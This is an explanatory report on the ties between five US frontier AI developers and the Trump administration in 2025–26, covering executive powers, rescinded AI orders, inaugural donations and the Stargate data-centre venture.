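# Frontier AI Companies and the US Executive Branch in 2025

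## Who were the companies, and what power did the executive branch hold over them?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In January 2025, the five American developers that mattered most to the federal government were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Donald Trump began his second term on 20 January, and over the following months these companies developed close ties with his executive branch, which consists of the president, the White House staff, and the federal departments and agencies. Executives appeared beside the president, and agencies bought the companies' models at very low prices or under very large contracts. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm, thought these ties could lead to a joint abuse of power. Other observers saw them as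 normal dealings between a rich industry and a new government.

### Cooperation, lobbying and collusion

Cooperation means work that a company does with an agency, under a contract or agreement, for purposes the law assigns to that agency. For example, an intelligence service cooperates with its supplier when it uses the supplier's chatbot to sort foreign-language reports. The public need not see every detail, since much defence work is secret, but someone outside the arrangement, whether a congressional committee, an inspector general or a judge, must be able to see the work and stop it.

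Lobbying means trying to persuade officials to make decisions that favour a company. It is legal, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires firms that employ lobbyists to register and report their spending every quarter. Companies usually lobby for a permit, a contract or a weaker rule. Lobbying can produce bad policy, but the officials remain answerable to voters and courts.

State–developer collusion is a much narrower term. It means that officials and the leaders of an AI developer use AI together to gain or keep power outside lawful checks. For example, a president's aides and a company's executives might agree to adapt a model to spy on opposition candidates, or to do the work of civil servants who had refused an unlawful order. The term doesn't cover selling the same model to government agencies for paperwork. It also excludes bribery, because an official can sell a favour without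 affecting anyone's hold on power, and coercion, in which officials force an unwilling company to comply. Coercion may concentrate power just as dangerously, but the company is then a victim and could become a witness.

### The five developers in January 2025

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released ChatGPT in 2022, was the best known of the five. Sam Altman ran it, and it depended on Microsoft, its largest investor, for most of its computing power.

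According to Scientific American, former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, believing the industry took safety too lightly. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the firm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, and its model is Claude. Amazon and Google had each invested billions of dollars in the company.

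Google, part of Alphabet, trained its Gemini models on chips it designed and sold cloud computing to governments. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Llama models for others to download. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build the Grok models, which it trained at a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk also ran SpaceX, a major federal contractor, and was about to lead the new administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. He was the only one of the five companies' leaders who would work in government while running his company.

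### Ties before 2025

Most of these companies already had dealings with Washington, and these had grown under President Joe Biden. In July 2023 Biden announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made voluntary safety commitments, which created no new legal duties. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside experts, and to protect unreleased weights from theft.

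In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created duties for AI companies. Section 4.3 also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an advisory board on AI safety and security with members from the private sector (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 14110*, 2024). Altman, Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai joined it in 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body inside the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release.

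Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after staff protests in 2018. But by December 2022 it was one of four companies on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" by name. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the second phrase. The new policy still forbade using the service to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. He later added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's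 research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new wording put legality ahead of safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic two years later centred on the same shift from safety to legality.

Anthropic loosened its terms too. In June 2024, it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that two Claude models were available through Amazon's government cloud and its marketplace for the US intelligence community. It had written contractual exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the terms for military users also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern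 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court also recorded as undisputed that those terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The date when Claude reached classified networks is less certain than Anthropic's statements suggest. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy there. A later Anthropic statement dates the company's support for the military to June 2024, but the announcement from that month does not mention classified networks. Open's *The Claude War* dates the company's partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to November 2024, with classified use afterwards. Scientific American likewise places the first known use of a large language model inside classified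 systems in late 2024, on a Palantir platform that could hold information up to the "secret" level. Intelligence agencies therefore had access by June 2024, and the public accounts support classified use from the end of that year.

In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and let American defence agencies use Llama. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to work on defences against drones. Four of the five developers thus had a working relationship with the national security agencies before Trump took office, and the owner of the fifth, xAI, had one through SpaceX.

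### What the executive branch could do without Congress

The executive branch's simplest power over AI developers is its purchasing. Agencies choose their suppliers within procurement law, and a contract brings a developer money and a reputation for reliability. The executive branch also controls the approvals developers need to enter the market. Anthropic's clearance to support top-secret work took 18 months of vetting by a Pentagon agency. Anthropic and Google were the most exposed developers in January 2025 because both already sold to defence customers. The government also has wide but limited power to stop buying. In 2026 the administration went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful but affirmed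 that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

Electricity and land had become nearly as important as sales, because training a frontier model now takes as much power as a town. On 14 January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites they could lease for AI data centres. Grant's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* reported with approval that Trump, in his first days back in office, promised to use emergency declarations to speed up construction of power plants beside such centres. xAI was exposed to federal influence because its Memphis site drew on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility whose directors the president appoints. The utility's board had approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024. Washington's control was only partial, since a county health department handled the air permits for the gas turbines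 xAI ran there.

The executive branch could use export licences to control where companies sent advanced chips and, potentially, their models. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Google, which runs data centres on several continents, stood to need licences for both chips and model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have been subject to the rule if they stored their next models in many foreign countries. The rule did not cover Meta's published weights. In May, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

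Law enforcement gave the new administration more targeted power over some of the companies. The Justice Department had sued Google in 2020 over its dominance in search, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the company had broken antitrust law. In January 2025 the two sides were preparing for a hearing on the penalty, and the department was asking the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. A second federal suit, over Google's advertising technology, awaited judgment.

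Meta faced a Federal Trade Commission suit, also from 2020, that sought to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, with trial due in April. Trump appointed the attorney general and chose the commission's chairman, so his officials could press, settle or drop either this case or the one against Google. They argued both in court that spring. The suits are evidence of how much the two companies had to fear from the administration, but poor evidence that closeness to it brought them relief. OpenAI faced no comparable suit, although three days before the inauguration commission staff had published a study of its partnership with Microsoft and of Anthropic's with Amazon and Google.

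The Defense Production Act is the bluntest of these powers. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and it lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others when national defence requires it. The government can also use it to demand information, as Biden did with AI. Under section 4.2 of his 2023 executive order, a company developing a sufficiently large model had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

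Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report. The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report them. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, so about 50,000 of them in one data centre would meet that threshold. xAI claimed to have 100,000 in Memphis in 2024.

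No court had ruled on how far the Defense Production Act applies to AI development. Trump cancelled Biden's use of the Act but could still use it himself, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions.

### The orders of 20 and 23 January

Finally, the executive branch could write and withdraw rules, and Trump used this power on his first day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from Arctic drilling to gender policy. Executive Order 14110 was among them, and the White House gave no separate reason for cancelling it. Its revocation removed the legal basis for requiring all five developers to report on training runs and safety tests. For the time being, Trump kept Biden's week-old order on federal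 sites for data centres, which helped developers build.

A second order, on 23 January, supplied the policy. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and calls for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It placed no duty on any developer. The work fell to officials, who had to

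- review everything that agencies had done under the 2023 order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy;
- revise, within 60 days, two budget-office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI;
- write an AI action plan within 180 days.

The White House explained the second order in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), arguing that Biden's requirements were "unnecessarily burdensome" and would stifle private innovation. It also wrongly said that the order of 23 January had revoked Biden's, and later accounts have repeated the mistake. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, according to a letter he sent to the Speaker of the House in March.

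The revocation did not end the voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give their models to the Commerce Department's testing group, which was renamed in June 2025. But developers could now keep their test results to themselves. In 2026, Trump partly reversed course by signing an order that sought government access to frontier models 30 days before release. An early draft would have made that access mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

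*White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Skadden, 2025) summarizes the focus of the July 2025 plan as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control. These are four of the areas where the president already had power in January.

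## What did the technology executives' presence at the January 2025 inauguration signal?

Several technology executives had some of the best seats when Trump took the oath of office on 20 January 2025, a few hours before he revoked Biden's AI order. Cold weather had moved the ceremony into the US Capitol Rotunda, which holds only about 600 people, according to WSB-TV's *What to know about the tech execs who were front and center* (2025).

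### Who attended and where they sat

The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech favored with better seats than Cabinet nominees at Trump inauguration* (2025) named six executives who sat directly behind Trump's family, closer to him than his cabinet nominees. They were Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Tim Cook of Apple and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok. Three of the five frontier AI developers (xAI, Meta and Google) had their leaders on the platform. Poynter noted that five Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, watched from an overflow room.

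Seating technology executives so near the president broke with custom. Such seats usually go to the president's family, former presidents and other honoured guests, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). At Trump's first inauguration in 2017, mostly family stood near him (Botros, 2025, *Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained on X that the billionaires had better seats than Trump's cabinet picks (Davies, 2025, Euronews).

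*Big Tech Embraces Trump*, by the liberal-leaning watchdog group Public Citizen, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among the executives who attended, but he isn't one of the six the Washington Examiner lists as seated behind the president's family. The day after the inauguration, he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a data-centre venture.

### The gifts

A president-elect's inaugural committee is a nonprofit that raises private money for the festivities. As Public Citizen explains, the law bars foreign donors but sets no limit on the size of a gift. Within 90 days after the ceremony, the committee must name anyone who gave $200 or more, but it doesn't have to disclose how it spends the money. Trump's committee offered donors tiers of benefits, the highest for $1 million and the lowest for $50,000.

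The AI developers, or people who ran them, gave the following sums, shown with those of three large companies that supply or invest in them:

| Donor | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | $1 million | Altman personally |
| Meta | $1 million | The company |
| Google | $1 million | The company |
| Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX, xAI) | $1 million | Unclear: Public Citizen lists the sum against Musk and his companies together |
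| Anthropic | $50,000 | The company |
| Amazon | $1 million | The company |
| Nvidia | $1 million | The company |
| Microsoft | $1 million pledged | The company |

The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee accepted $246.8 million in donations and refunded $6.2 million, according to the version of its *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) filed with the Federal Election Commission on 31 July. A $1 million gift was about 0.4% of the total, and Anthropic's gift was 0.02%. The form prints donors and sums out of order, so a quick reading can credit Anthropic with the $1 million that Anheuser-Busch gave. Based on totals from Quartz, $1 million would have been 0.9% of the $106.8 million Trump's committee raised in 2017 and 1.6% of the $61.8 million Biden's raised in 2021. No single technology company gave a large share of the 2025 money, but Schouten, Wright and Matthews, in *Donald Trump raised nearly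 $240 million for his inauguration*, counted more than 130 gifts of at least $1 million, which together made up about 60% of it.

Most of the technology companies gave far more than they had to earlier inaugurations. Michigan Public's *Tech moguls Altman, Bezos and Zuckerberg donate to Trump's inauguration fund* reported that Amazon gave $58,000 in 2017 and $276,000 in 2021. Its 2025 gift was 17 times the first amount and nearly four times the second. Meta had never given to an inauguration before. GZERO Media's *Graphic Truth* reported that Google more than tripled its previous donations and Microsoft doubled its usual donation. Anthropic and xAI cannot be compared with 2017 because they did not exist then.

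Amazon's recorded gift and the $1 million that Quartz lists from Qualcomm, a chip designer, contradict a report that Biden refused technology money in 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech billionaires Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman help bankroll Trump's inauguration* relayed the report, which would make the comparison with 2021 unfair if it were true.

### The approach to Trump before the ceremony

Technology executives began courting Trump soon after the election. Zuckerberg dined at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in late November 2024, and Meta's donation followed within weeks. In mid-December Bezos was planning a visit and Pichai had a meeting scheduled. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, appeared with Trump at the club on 16 December and promised to invest at least $100 billion in the United States. Altman pledged his donation that month and said in a statement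 that Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI".

Trump enjoyed the attention. He told reporters at Mar-a-Lago that everybody had fought him in his first term, then said, "In this term, everybody wants to be my friend." The Associated Press' *Big tech has poured millions into Trump's inaugural fund* (2024) reported the remark along with what the industry wanted, including lighter AI rules, more electricity for data centres and more lenient antitrust policy.

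In his farewell address on 15 January, Biden warned that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America". Tech.co's *All the Big Tech CEOs in Attendance at Trump's Inauguration* quoted the warning beside its list of expected guests. Biden was describing the political influence of the very rich in general, a broader worry than collusion between the state and AI developers, and neither the guest list nor the gifts could confirm it.

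### Why so small a gift can be a signal

In economics, a signal is an action that lets observers infer something they can't see directly. Trump could not see how an executive would behave in a future dispute with his administration, but he could see who donated to the inauguration, who attended and who praised him. A gift had to be public to work as a signal. The law did not require the inaugural committee to name its donors until April, yet OpenAI confirmed Altman's gift on 13 December, the day the committee received it. The New York Times, as quoted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2025), reported that companies announced gifts early partly because they wanted it widely known that they were backing Trump's return.

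The gift was also cheap. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley at the University of Washington, told NPR that $1 million is "a rounding error" to a multi-trillion-dollar company. Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion at the time, so it gave less than a millionth of its value. A Yahoo Finance analysis in Tiger Brokers' *Chicken, crypto and Nvidia* counted over 650 donors and more than 120 gifts of exactly $1 million. Because there were so many donors, and friends and opponents could both afford to give, Trump could learn very little from a gift about who his allies were. He could learn more when a large company did not give, since it presumably had a reason for withholding such a small amount.

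A cautious company would compare the cost of giving with the expected cost of not giving when others do, which is the chance that the president punishes it multiplied by the resulting loss. In 2019, Amazon argued in court that Trump's bias had harmed its chances of winning a $10 billion Pentagon contract. If a tenth of such a contract were profit, a $1 million gift would pay for itself by lowering the chance of losing the contract by 0.1 percentage points. A company could therefore have reason to give even if it expected no favour and thought punishment unlikely.

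It is unknown whether Trump would have punished anyone for not donating. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, publicly declined to donate, citing his ownership of Time magazine, which had just named Trump its Person of the Year. But he also praised the incoming administration as more willing to listen to the industry than Biden's, so his case is a weak test of whether refusing to donate would have brought punishment.

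### Favour, protection or courtesy?

Many observers thought the donors were seeking favours. The New York Times, in a story carried by the Deccan Herald, attributed the record total to corporate America's desire "to curry favor with a famously transactional president". Sludge (2025) described a searchable database that matches inaugural donors with benefits they later received, such as halted enforcement actions. Because the database starts from the donors, it can't show that the gifts caused the benefits. Hundreds of large companies gave, and a business-friendly government would have helped many of them anyway.

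Kang (2025) reported in April, in *Tech CEOs Spent Millions Courting Trump. It Has Yet to Pay Off*, that Trump had done little in return for the industry's gestures, and that his new tariffs would make it much more expensive for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft to build AI supercomputers. That was less than three months into the term, too soon to tell whether the gestures had worked. Gift size was a poor guide to government treatment later in the year too. Anthropic gave a twentieth of what Altman gave, yet in July it won a Pentagon award alongside OpenAI, Google and xAI.

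Some donors had more obvious reasons to want protection. Facebook had banned Trump for two years after the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, Trump had threatened to jail Zuckerberg, and the Federal Trade Commission's suit was still pending. Platformer's *The platforms cash in their chips with Trump* reports that Zuckerberg co-hosted an inaugural reception and that Meta paid a further $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought. The FTC's suit still went to trial in April, so Meta had not by then received any protection it hoped for in that case.

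Altman faced a different threat because Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was about to become one of the president's closest advisers. Altman said publicly that he was "not that worried" and that it would be "profoundly un-American" for Musk to use political power against competitors. Altman's gift is consistent with wanting protection from a rival, but the only reason he gave was to keep America ahead in AI.

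Protection doesn't explain every gift. Perplexity, an AI search company, pledged $1 million although it hadn't existed during Trump's first term. Botros (2024, *Tech giants, Wall Street, and corporate elite are pouring millions*) quoted its chief business officer, who contrasted the company with donors that were "mending a frayed relationship".

There is also evidence that the executives' presence signaled courtesy. Large companies commonly give to the inaugurations of presidents of both parties, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin did in 2017 and 2021. Reuters (2017) reported that AT&T gave nearly $2.1 million in cash and services to Trump's first inauguration, while it was seeking approval to buy Time Warner, but had given $4.6 million to Barack Obama's in 2013. The 2025 filing lists $1 million from AT&T's services company. For such a firm, an inaugural gift may be little more than a routine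 expense. Amazon streamed Biden's inauguration on Prime Video and planned to stream Trump's in 2025.

But courtesy can't explain a 17-fold increase in Amazon's donation or a first gift from Meta. The event didn't need the money either. Steve Kerrigan, who oversaw both of Obama's inaugural committees and now chairs the Massachusetts Democratic Party, told CNN that about $54 million paid for Obama's first inauguration, which had ten official balls, compared with three at Trump's second. O'Mara also thought the openness was new, because technology companies used to support an incoming administration through private meetings and trade associations.

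Most of the AI donors gave the standard $1 million, which looks more like an effort to avoid being conspicuously absent than a bid for a specific decision. A company seeking a particular favour would probably scale its gift to what it hoped to gain. Ripple Labs, a cryptocurrency firm that wanted relief from regulation, gave nearly $4.9 million. However, the price of the top donor tier would also have pulled sums towards $1 million. Protection is the best explanation for Meta and Amazon, which had old quarrels with Trump. For Google and Altman, the evidence doesn't show whether they sought protection or favour, and they could have sought both.

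### What attendance cannot show, and who stayed away

Nobody outside the meetings knows what the executives promised Trump or what he promised them. Meta's spokesperson confirmed the November dinner but did not share what was said. The hosts chose the seating, and having a row of former critics behind him was useful to Trump whatever they thought of him. Money alone did not decide who got a place. Chew had a seat on the platform, although Public Citizen attributes only $50,000 in donations to TikTok's side, while Altman had given 20 times as much. The ceremony is good evidence that several AI developers had access to the president, but not that any of them had colluded with him.

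Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia do not appear on Public Citizen's list of attendees or Tech.co's list of expected guests. Microsoft and Nvidia had each pledged or given $1 million. Amodei had endorsed Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, and had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post that he later deleted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. The inaugural committee still received $50,000 from Anthropic on 8 January, an amount that matched the lowest donor tier.

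In 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the administration disliked the company partly because "we haven't donated to Trump", whereas OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had "donated a lot" (The Decoder). Brockman and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee. Amodei may have meant campaign money, but his claim about Anthropic is wrong if its inaugural gift counts. He soon apologised for the memo's tone and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Fortune, 2026).

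The memo is still direct testimony from the head of an AI developer that withholding money and praise had negative consequences. But he wrote it during a quarrel with both the government and OpenAI, and the Pentagon had a separate complaint about Anthropic's usage policy.

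## What was Stargate, and what did the government contribute to it?

Sam Altman watched Trump's inauguration from an overflow room, according to a New York Times story in The Japan Times (2025). The next day he stood beside Trump at the White House as the president announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. Altman had prepared for the announcement in a 25-minute phone call with Trump days earlier. Three people familiar with the call told The New York Times that he had predicted the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that matches human intelligence, during Trump's term.

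### The announcement of 21 January 2025

In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank described Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI, and promised to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The statement set out the partners' roles, and press reports that week gave their planned contributions.

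| Partner | Role | Reported first commitment |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Lead partner, responsible for finance; Masayoshi Son chairs the venture | $19 billion, for a 40% stake |
| OpenAI | Lead partner, responsible for operations | $19 billion, for a 40% stake |
| Oracle, a software and cloud-computing company | Investor and technology partner | $7 billion |
| MGX, an investment fund that belongs to the Abu Dhabi government | Investor | $7 billion |
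| Microsoft, Nvidia and Arm, a chip designer | Technology partners | None |

The commitments total $52 billion, about half of what the partners said they would start spending immediately. The rest would have to come from other investors and lenders.

At the ceremony, Trump promised to "help a lot through emergency declarations" and to make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). When a reporter asked if he would rescind Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, he said he liked the idea of opening the land. He offered no federal money, and two days later he told reporters that the government was not putting anything up. Abu Dhabi's government was the only one with a stake in Stargate.

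Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, directing agencies to use their existing emergency powers to approve energy projects faster. The declaration could not fund those projects. It also mattered little to the only Stargate site then under construction, in Abilene, Texas, because most of Texas has its own electricity grid, which federal energy regulators largely do not oversee.

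### Did the partners have the money?

Musk attacked the project within hours, although he was advising the president. He wrote on X that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also said he hoped Musk would "mostly put [America] first" in his new role. Trump played down the quarrel, telling reporters that Musk hated one of the people in the deal.

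As OpenAI's competitor and opponent in court, Musk had reasons to disparage the project, but he seems to have been right that the partners did not yet have $100 billion. Altman's invitation did little to rebut him, because the Abilene site had other backers and its progress did not show whether SoftBank had the money. Siegler, a technology blogger, quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives "were struggling to secure the $100 billion they needed for Stargate" while they built their political connections. Son told Trump that the partners had signed the day before, yet in their written statement they were still finalising "definitive agreements".

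SoftBank could borrow, however, and in April 2025 it said it expected to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders. Few infrastructure projects have all their money at the start, so Musk's criticism weakens the claim about immediate spending more than it weakens the four-year goal.

### What existed before Trump took office

The name Stargate was in use at least ten months before the ceremony. In March 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data-centre project with a supercomputer called Stargate, to launch in 2028, according to KSL's *Trump announces private-sector $500B investment in AI infrastructure*.

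The Texas site was also well under way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres, dates the first land clearing at Abilene to May 2024. In July Crusoe, the developer, announced a 200-megawatt data centre there that would grow to 1.2 gigawatts, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024). Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. OpenAI was therefore the intended user of Abilene before the Stargate company existed. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power and accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity, which let OpenAI deal directly with Oracle and others.

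At the ceremony, Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told Trump that the project "would simply be impossible" without him, but moments later said that the first data centres were already under construction, with ten buildings in progress. Son said that the partners would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost. His claim is harder to dismiss because he may have meant SoftBank's money, which was new. Son also said that Trump had responded to his December pledge by telling him to "go for $200 [billion]", and that he had now come back with $500 billion. Trump nonetheless told reporters that Stargate came on top of Son's earlier pledge.

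### Building and financing, 2025–26

The Abilene campus went up quickly, mostly with outside money. Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, formed a $15 billion joint venture to build it, according to Converge Digest. In May 2025 JPMorgan agreed to lend a further $2.3 billion. The first building was fully operational by late September. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the campus had cost $31.2 billion and could supply 824 megawatts to its computers, which had the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. That cost is only about 6% of Stargate's planned $500 billion, though Abilene is one of several sites.

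The joint venture that Trump had announced moved more slowly. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about terms, including where to build. In August Bloomberg reported that the venture had not started work or raised funds towards the $500 billion. OpenAI had made its own agreement with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and it called these sites Stargate too. The name now covered most of OpenAI's large data-centre contracts, whoever paid for them. In September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites, which they said brought the total to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. These totals were plans, and most of the capacity had not yet been built.

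In March 2026 it became public that the partners' talks to raise Abilene's capacity from about 1.2 to 2 gigawatts had collapsed. They failed over financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of what it needed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Relations between Oracle and Crusoe had also suffered after winter weather disrupted the cooling system and forced several buildings offline for days. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but it was defending the main campus, which had not been cancelled. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow confirmed that the expansion was off and that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track (Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026)). Microsoft eventually took the extra space, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

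Oracle carried much of the financial strain. After weeks of investor doubt, it said in November 2026 that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, following a $20 billion sale of shares and debt. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the financing includes money from Oracle's own vendors.

### The overseas projects

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help foreign governments build data centres in coordination with the US government. The first project, Stargate UAE, followed on 22 May, a week after Trump visited Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. OpenAI said it had worked closely with the US government on the plan and thanked Trump for his support.

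The government's help was essential in this case. Nvidia could not ship its best chips to the Emirates without a licence from the Commerce Department, so the administration could have stopped the project by doing nothing. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Stargate Norway and Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in July and September, needed much less from the US government because chip exports to close allies face few restrictions. The British announcement coincided with Trump's state visit. In Argentina, OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent in October for a project worth up to $25 billion. By May 2026, however, the country's economy ministry had received no formal application for its investment incentives.

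### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps government would help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", or guarantee. Under a loan guarantee, taxpayers cover the lender's loss if the borrower fails to pay, so lenders charge less interest and lend more for each dollar the borrower puts in. That would be valuable to a company buying chips that may be obsolete within a few years. By then OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and its annualised revenue was roughly $20 billion.

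Within hours, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her choice of word had "muddied the point". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed loan guarantees, but only for chip factories in the United States.

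His denial was narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI was already seeking other forms of public help. On 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, the company had asked the White House science office in a letter to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit isn't a backstop, because lenders still bear the risk of default, but it would have moved part of the cost to taxpayers. There is no evidence that the administration had promised a guarantee, and Sacks publicly ruled one out in his reply.

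### Federal land and Japanese money in Ohio

By 2026 the government was contributing more than encouragement. In March, three cabinet secretaries travelled to Piketon, Ohio, to announce a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus on the site of a former uranium plant. WTOP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reports that the site was on a list of 16 that the Energy Department had offered to technology companies the year before. A fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026) gives the terms:

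- the department leases federal land to an affiliate of SB Energy, SoftBank's energy business;
- SB Energy pays for faster clean-up of the site and for $4.2 billion of transmission lines;
- Japan provides $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power, as part of its trade agreement with the United States.

The Japanese money is the closest thing to public finance in the project. It came from a $550 billion commitment that Trump obtained in trade negotiations, and the two governments' memorandum lets the president choose which projects to fund. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Japanese partnership "a direct result" of Trump's trade policies. Congress did not appropriate the money, and the fact sheet lists no federal grant or loan, but the executive branch directed a very large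 sum toward powering a private campus.

OpenAI became the tenant in August, five months after the federal announcement. It agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) thanked the Trump administration for helping to redevelop the site but did not use the name Stargate. Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026) cites a Heatmap News report that the administration was also hurrying the environmental review of the gas plant, which would be the largest fossil-fuel power station in American history.

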